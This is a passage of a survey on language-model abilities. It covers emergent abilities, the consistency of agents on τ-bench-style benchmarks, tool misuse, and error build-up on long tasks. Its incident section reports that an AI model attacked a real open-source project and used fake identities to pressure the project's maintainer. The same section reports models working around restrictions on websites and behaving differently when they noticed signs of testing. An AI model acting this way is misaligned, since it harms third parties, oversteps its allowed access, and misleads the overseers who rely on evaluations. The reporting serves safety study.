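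Studies disagree about how much induction heads contribute to learning from examples in context. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a small share of these heads in two models. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32 per cent, close to chance, and the examples lost most of their benefit on language tasks. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that some heads behave partly like induction heads and partly like the heads that carry function vectors. They disabled each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then harmed learning from examples no more than disabling random heads, whereas disabling function-vector heads still harmed it seriously.

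Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during training. Many changed from induction heads into function-vector heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a first step towards the more abstract mechanism. The disagreement probably also depends on the task, because continuing a pattern of symbols is much closer to copying than naming a capital city.

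### The claim that abilities appear suddenly

In-context learning is often called an emergent ability because nobody trained models for it directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an emergent ability as one that large models have and small models lack. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from small models.

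Wei and colleagues' examples of emergent abilities include arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 never beat chance, and its developers suspected its design was the cause. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and 540 billion parameters. Asking models to reason step by step helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues stressed that such thresholds also depend on the quality of the data and the training, so no ability has a fixed size at which it appears.

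### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has n tokens, then

exact match ≈ pⁿ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p)

The formulas treat errors as independent, which is only roughly true. For an answer of ten tokens, they give the following results.

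| Accuracy per token | Answers with all ten tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.15 from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Yet exact match rises from about 11 to 60 per cent in the last step, while its rise in the first would hardly show on a graph. Early progress is even harder to see on a short test, because a model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would fail every question on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

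*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites what it calls a striking jump in three-digit addition, from 1 per cent correct at 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If one treats each answer as three independent digits, these scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit. Per-digit accuracy then rises no more per doubling in model size between 13 and 175 billion parameters than between 6 and 13 billion.

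Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real outputs. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger tests showed that even the small models did better than chance. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

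This argument explains the shape of the curve, but it does not make exact match a bad measure. Berti and colleagues point out that an answer of 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that counting the edits needed to correct an answer does a poor job of separating easy questions from hard ones. A tool call with one wrong digit may also be useless, so a smooth gain in accuracy per token can make a model useful quite suddenly. Someone tracking accuracy per token could still have predicted the change.

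### Loss, luck and the training data

Size is a rough guide to how much a model has learned, since a small model may train on more text than a large one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of size. They tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters as they trained on the same body of text. At equal loss, the three models scored nearly the same. On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional examinations and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually.

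When Du and colleagues gave partial credit by measuring the probability of the correct answer, the threshold remained on the two examination tests. Marking each answer right or wrong therefore cannot explain every threshold. The Brier score, another continuous measure, began improving earlier, but it also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers.

Loss predicts ability best when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they learn from the same mix of text, although the relationship is not always predictable. Berti and colleagues describe two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities after a change in the data. Xie and colleagues also found that larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, though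 all the networks they tested were small.

Chance in training can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers of each size, which differed only in the random seed that set their starting parameters and the order of their data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If that share is 30 per cent at one size and 70 per cent at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size will see a failure followed by a success about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and may conclude that the ability appears at a threshold size.

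The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create them. Models with fewer than three layers never succeeded, so there was also a real minimum size. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split when they retrained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model from 80 different starting points, using some examination questions. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A sudden rise on such a test may partly reflect learning the answer format rather than a sudden gain in knowledge.

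Berti and colleagues review two further results, only one of which found a sharp transition. Sun and Wang (2025) compared 5,755 public models on twelve tests and found gradual, uneven trends on all of them. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into web text. Models memorised almost none of the biographies when these made up less than a certain share of the mixture, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but learned them above that share. This transition appeared even in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training, in several continuous statistics of a model's output at once.

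### Abilities by type of emergence

A model can gradually develop an ability it wasn't trained for, and an ability that appears suddenly may still be predictable. The table applies these distinctions to results from 2025 and 2026. The entries on linked facts and harmful conduct come from studies that Berti and colleagues review, and the coding result comes from the ToRL and ReTool experiments.

| Ability | Recent evidence | Did training target it? | Was it sudden? | Could anyone predict it? |
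|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a task from examples | Function-vector heads drive it in 12 models (Yin and Steinhardt) | No, in base models | Not necessarily; the heads develop during training | Partly; theory predicts when induction heads form in a simple case |
| Adding longer numbers than in training | Runs split into successes and failures (Zhao and colleagues) | Only for shorter numbers | Yes, in single runs | The success rate changes smoothly, but single runs vary |
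| Answering examination questions | No sharp transition across thousands of models (Sun and Wang) | Sometimes | Not across many models | Partly, from loss |
| Recalling facts from rare texts | Transition at a critical share of the data (Gu and colleagues) | Yes, the text contains them | Yes | Not from overall loss alone |
| Combining several linked facts | Success comes long after training loss levels off | Yes, with added facts | Yes, during training | Not established |
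| Correcting code after an error | Arose when training rewarded correct answers | Only indirectly | Not established | Not established |
| Harmful conduct beyond the training examples | Narrow training led to broader misbehaviour | No | Not established | Not established |

Developers now use post-training to train models directly for many abilities on the 2022 list, such as following instructions and solving mathematical problems, so a current model's success at them is weak evidence of what emerges from text prediction alone.

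A model's accuracy is also still hard to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple curve when researchers control the training closely, but that forecasts are much less reliable across models trained differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies the variety of these curves as a major obstacle. A surprising result may therefore reflect a poor forecast rather than a change in the kind of computation the model performs.

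Many of these abilities may really be one. Sheng Lu and others tested four families of models on 22 tasks and found that, without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on 20 of them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the supposed abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Berti and colleagues doubt that this holds for later models, such as DeepSeek-R1. Even if it does, pretraining did not directly target in-context learning either, so there would be fewer emergent abilities rather than none.

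### Emergence and understanding

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that the shape of a performance curve is not enough to determine whether anything has emerged. In physics, emergence means that a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict a system's behaviour. Engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explains an ability without referring to individual parameters.

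Krakauer and colleagues consider this standard especially important for systems that learn from complex data, because training may have built in the ability piece by piece. They give the example of a computer program that works only once someone writes its last loop, so its performance jumps even though nothing has emerged. By the same reasoning, a sudden gain in performance is not evidence of understanding in any of the four senses. Nor is a gradual gain evidence against it, since people often come to understand things gradually.

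Function vectors meet part of this standard. They are compact, they vary with the task, and adding them changes the model's behaviour in new contexts. But they start a computation that later layers carry out, so they don't explain the whole ability. Berti and colleagues point to a fuller mechanism for abstract patterns, in which some attention heads turn tokens into symbols, others continue the pattern among the symbols, and others retrieve the matching token. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have no such explanation yet.

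Whether training targeted an ability is more relevant to functional understanding, which requires using information appropriately in new situations. A model that learns what "foo" and "bar" stand for from a few examples does this to a modest degree. Such success is evidence of flexibility only if the training data did not contain the same problem in another form, which outsiders can seldom check for commercial models.

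Krakauer and colleagues set a higher bar for intelligence, which they connect with understanding. A calculator has many capabilities but cannot adapt its method for square roots to a new problem. In their view, an intelligent system would solve many problems with a few concepts it can reuse and modify. They cite an experiment in which people and monkeys learned associations between symbols by trial and error and developed similar patterns of brain activity. In people, a spoken instruction could produce the same pattern within minutes. They write that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in a language model.

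In-context learning comes closer to that experiment than their conclusion suggests, because a few examples can set up a reusable internal state without further training. However, the function vectors that Todd and colleagues found trigger tasks the model had already learned, such as translation. In the experiments with new labels, large models went beyond such tasks, but only to simple rules for classifying text.

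## How consistently models choose well on repeated, reworded and real tasks

Anyone who lets a model issue refunds or change bookings needs to know its average success rate, and also whether it would succeed again if the same request were repeated or reworded.

### Two agents with the same average

As with the two assistants that each completed 80 per cent of a hundred tasks, an agent that averages 50 per cent may be steady, always completing the same half of its tasks, or erratic, with an even chance at every task on every attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced pass^k to tell such agents apart. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

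| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The last figure is 0.5⁸. The erratic agent is better for a programmer who can automatically test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, but far worse for an airline, because each attempt affects a real customer and the airline can't choose the best of eight.

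To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, then four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 0.4. Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

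If p is the average success rate, pass^k lies between pᵏ and p. It equals pᵏ if every task is equally hard for the agent, and p if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. A measured value close to p therefore means the agent mostly fails the same tasks each time.

### How τ-bench scores an agent

τ-bench places an agent in a simulated shop or airline. The agent's context contains a policy document and descriptions of tools that read or change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

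When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. For Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of the bottle, with the refund to the right credit card, and the messages must include 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. It can word its messages and look things up in any way. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still score 1 if it broke the shop's policy by processing the return without asking Davis to confirm.

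In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Its average chance of completing a shop task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was about 25 per cent. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been about 2 per cent (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent or usually unsuccessful on others.

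Those results are out of date. Sierra, the company that built the benchmark, reports in *𝜏-knowledge* that leading models routinely exceed 80 per cent on a first attempt in the older settings. Errors in the benchmark also caused some of the old failures. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Separately, test examples in one agent's scaffold inflated its results, so *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton, removed it.

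Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in 2026, corrected many of the old tasks and added harder ones. In its banking tasks, the agent has to search 698 documents for the rules that apply, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks on a first attempt. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty, since giving the agents the right documents raised the best score to about 40 per cent.

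GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4 per cent, and its rate of success in all four attempts (pass^4) was 20.6 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-5.2. Pass^4 rose faster than the score, which suggests a real gain in consistency, although the later tests also gave every model a wider choice of search methods. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* put Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 per cent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. These are average scores, so pass^4 can't be calculated from them.

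The transcripts also show differences in judgement. Sierra found that many models took the right actions and then added others the customer had not requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. GPT-5.5 got better results than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches per task (9.1 compared with 19.4), so the improvement came from better searches.

### Twenty attempts at the same task

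Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of repeated attempts at the same task in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm, and had each model attempt every task 20 times. As in τ-bench, software checks the final records, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure.

The table gives results for three models. The last column is pass^20 divided by the average, which is the share of a model's successes that came from tasks it never failed.

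| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts | Successes from tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on average success but by 30 points on success in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 resembles the steady agent, while the small Qwen model is closer to the erratic one. Qwen solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once, but on more than three-quarters of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. It could evidently do those tasks, but not reliably enough for a business to leave it to do them alone.

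A good average in one field also does not reliably predict a good average in another. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69 per cent of the retail tasks but only 8 per cent of the insurance tasks. Newer models do not always score higher than older ones. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3 per cent, while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4 per cent.

Smaller studies found the same gap. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, from October 2026, repeated benchmark tasks five times. Of the 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. The paper also explains that this instability is easy to miss because each model's average barely moved. Tasks with a recorded success tended to score lower when repeated, tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher, and the two changes nearly cancelled. Most tasks gave almost identical scores every time. The variation came from a minority of tasks,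 ranging from 18 per cent for one OpenAI model to 46 per cent for one of Anthropic's.

The scaffold, the agent software around a model, also affects how consistently the model succeeds. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 programming tasks in engineering simulation, both with scaffolds and in a single pass. Scaffolds improved on the single pass mostly by helping models succeed more often on tasks they could already solve some of the time. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with the OpenHands scaffold, had a pass^3 of 78.8 per cent.

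### Rewording, faults and confidence

Repeating a task exactly tests only one kind of reliability, while *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (final version, 2026) measures twelve. It tested 15 models, released over about two years, on 26 corrected airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as date formats and field names.

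| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and resources used across runs | Outcomes still vary; kinds of action are more stable than their order |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests, relative to normal accuracy | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence with actual success, through calibration, discrimination and a combined score | Calibration has improved; discrimination has improved only on τ-bench |
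| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The metric for consistent outcomes scores each task (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. By design, it does not reward accuracy, so five failures in five runs score 1, the same as five successes. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The steady agent would score 1 even though it fails half its tasks. The erratic agent would average 0.2 with five runs per task, and close to 0 with many.

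Results varied between runs even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which should make a model choose the same tokens every time. The number of requests a server handles together can change the order in which its hardware adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. A tiny difference can make a different token the most probable, and the model then continues from a different context. Agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these tests suggest. The larger models were often no more consistent than the smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

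Agents mostly handled tool timeouts and errors well, but rewording the user's request sometimes made them less accurate. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which imitate hurried typing, as in "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service request leads to one of a few actions however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to a different search. Hurried typing can also make a question less precise, which may explain some of the loss.

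Sierra tested voice agents from three companies on customer-service tasks over simulated telephone calls. The agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of tasks with clear sound and no interruptions, and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or email address and could not verify the customer's identity.

Li and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of failed attempts to trouble with tools, and over 96 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. This seems to conflict with the good results with tool faults, but their category is much wider. It includes searches that found nothing and actions that the system refused because some condition was not met. Agents sometimes carried on as if a refused action had succeeded. An agent can repeat a call after a timeout, but it needs another plan if the system rejects a refund because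 the order has not arrived. Li and colleagues also assigned the categories from visible signs in the transcripts, which may not be the underlying causes.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence on each. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its success rate, but it has no discrimination because its confidence is the same on every task. A manager could predict the number of failures but would not know which results to check. Recent models, especially Claude models, have become better calibrated. On τ-bench, however, most models' confidence still distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

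Overall reliability improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily on both. This reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Part of the small gain may come from higher accuracy, because the study measures predictability as one minus the average squared error of the agent's confidence. An agent that always reports its true average success rate would score 0.75 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.91 at 90 per cent, even though it would be no better at telling which tasks it will fail.

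Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research, that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need to succeed 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, a service with 10,000 requests a day would still get 100 wrong. They expect the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99. This is their reply to the objection that accuracy will eventually make these concerns irrelevant, since an agent that never fails is perfectly reliable. They accept that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and that reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster.

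The newest models in their tests were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May 2026. Li and colleagues added Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra but did not reword requests or inject faults. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026.

### Four ways to misuse a tool

An agent can fail a task by never consulting a tool or by consulting it and ignoring the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these cases with 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns an invented value that differs from the one the model probably remembers. For example, a tool might give a company's revenue as 73 million dollars when the commonly reported figure is 50 million. The model's answer then shows whether it used the result. For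 the other 250 questions, the model has the same tools but doesn't need them.

Soni counts three failures on the first group: skipping the tool, ignoring its result, and inventing details that the tool did not return. On the second group, Soni counts a fourth failure, calling the tool needlessly. A fixed set of rules and two language models each label every response, and the final label is the one the majority chose.

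| Model | Correct use of the tool | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Details invented | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

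Grok-4.3 scored highest of the 19 ranked models, though its lead over the next two was too small to be sure of. On questions that needed a tool, the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B was not calling it. Most models used the result when they did make the call. The two Llama models also called tools on most of the questions that needed none. The larger Llama did this less often than the smaller one, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the larger Llama, made no needless calls.

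These rates apply to one set of instructions and can change greatly under another. In arithmetic tests by Cheng and colleagues, the same Llama-3.1-8B used a calculator on only 26 per cent of the problems for which it needed one. The contrast fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the prompt's format strongly affects whether a model starts a tool call. A stable judgement about when tools help would probably not produce such different rates.

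ToolFailBench also counts agreement with the tool as correct. That is right for its questions, but a model that accepted any result would get full marks on this part of the test, even though it would also accept a product of 0 from a broken calculator. A fuller test of appropriate behaviour would include tools that are sometimes wrong in ways the model could notice. The ranking includes no GPT-6 or Gemini models and no Claude model later than version 4.5, and each model answered each question only once.

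### Paid freelance projects

Tests that use simulated shops and invented facts are easy to score, but they leave out much of what makes real work difficult. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

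This very large gain in average success rules out the view that agents succeed only in artificial tests. But a client who gave Fable 5.2 such a project would still receive work worse than a professional's more often than not. The index also doesn't show whether a second attempt at the same project would turn out as well as the first. That matters less here than in a bank, because a client can look at the work before accepting it.

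### Judging an action and taking it

An agent can complete its task every time by using unacceptable methods. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about this because they involved real people and organisations outside the tests.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI stopped the tests after its monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and reported that no harm resulted. The test conditions differed from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

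The agent might have misunderstood its situation. A model that mistakes a real project for part of an exercise may attack it without being disposed to harm real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood its actions were real. In four other incidents, which Anthropic later assessed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

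*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, tested this explanation. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model about the action separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A simple lack of information therefore cannot explain the behaviour, since the model could make the right judgement when asked but did not act on it during the task.

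The two results are compatible for a sequence model. A question about whether an attack is harmful is a different context from a half-finished attack, and training can make a model likely to answer the question well without making it likely to act well partway through the attack. The correct answer also doesn't prove that the model believes the attack is harmful, since it may only be the usual reply to such a question. In the functional sense of understanding, the model understood the harm when it answered the question but not when it acted.

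Less serious cases support the same conclusion. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described actions that Claude had taken on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Because such reports collect failures, they don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

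Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their outputs more often included remarks that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore be partly a response to signs of testing, and the models might behave differently without those signs.

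## How errors build up over long tasks, and how checking contains them

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. In a 2023 debate Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are unfit for long outputs for this reason. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that a model continues from its own output). The calculation is the same as for exact-match scores. If each step is right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result, all t steps are right with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99, a model completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

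Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. They solved it for the length of task, H, at which the success rate has fallen to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

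Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but lets a model manage tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the model would barely appear to improve.

Both arguments are based on the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for the calculation, then measured what happens to the error rate.

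### A running total

The task needs almost no skill. The context contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the dictionary provides all the knowledge the model needs and the words it receives are the plan, the task tests only whether the model can keep carrying out the plan.

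Sinha and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. A constant accuracy of about 0.955 per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above 0.955, so its accuracy must have fallen. The researchers confirmed this by scoring each addition separately, so that a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake.

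The length of the context alone might have caused the decline. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the models' past answers themselves and controlled what share of them were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level in the smaller models and nearly perfect in models with more than 200 billion parameters. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. This tendency to make more mistakes when the context contains earlier ones is called self-conditioning.

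Self-conditioning is close to self-delusion, since in both cases a model treats its own output as evidence. But the planted errors are evidence about what kind of text this is, and a text with many wrong sums probably continues with another. The same tendency to infer from context makes in-context learning possible. Large models follow reversed labels in a prompt more readily than small ones do, so size alone is unlikely to stop them from following their own mistakes.

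Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the history may influence them less because the software deletes their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning does not refer back to old answers. Removing past turns from the context also helped models without such training, which favours the second explanation, although both could be true. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough to remove the effect.

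Reasoning also let models add more numbers in a single turn. Without it, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 9,750 steps. These are 2025 models, and addition is much tidier than most work, but such a low error rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model predicting from its own output must soon go wrong.

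### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about long tasks. It tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size and found that performance dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, even when the prompt explained how to solve them. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

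Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a tiny error rate can make the success rate collapse. A model that used the right method but made an average of one error per thousand moves would solve seven disks (127 moves) 88 per cent of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 36 per cent of the time and twelve disks (4,095 moves) less than 2 per cent of the time. Sinha and colleagues add that the models at first followed the correct plan for many steps, so they evidently had one. Errors in carrying out the plan would also explain why spelling out the method helped so little.

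*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a reply by Opus and Lawsen, who found that the same models could write a short Python program that printed the whole solution. A model that can do this understands the puzzle, in the functional sense, at least well enough to state a general method. Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether a model could also apply that method thousands of times in a row without tools.

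Random slips do not explain every error. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the method in the prompt and measured the error rate on each move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 per cent on any move. In Checkers Jumping, where two equal rows of pieces must change places, most moves caused almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so the puzzle cannot be the only cause. A model that has grasped a rule should not fail repeatedly in a few positions. The critics are right that a collapse on long puzzles does not show an inability to reason, but some of the failures are more systematic than the word "execution" suggests.

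### Time horizons on software tasks

The evaluation non-profit METR measures how long a task real agents can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The agent itself may take much less time. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve:

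log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The constant α describes the agent's general ability, and β describes how quickly its success declines as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which P falls to 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for the stricter version.

| Agent | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
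| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

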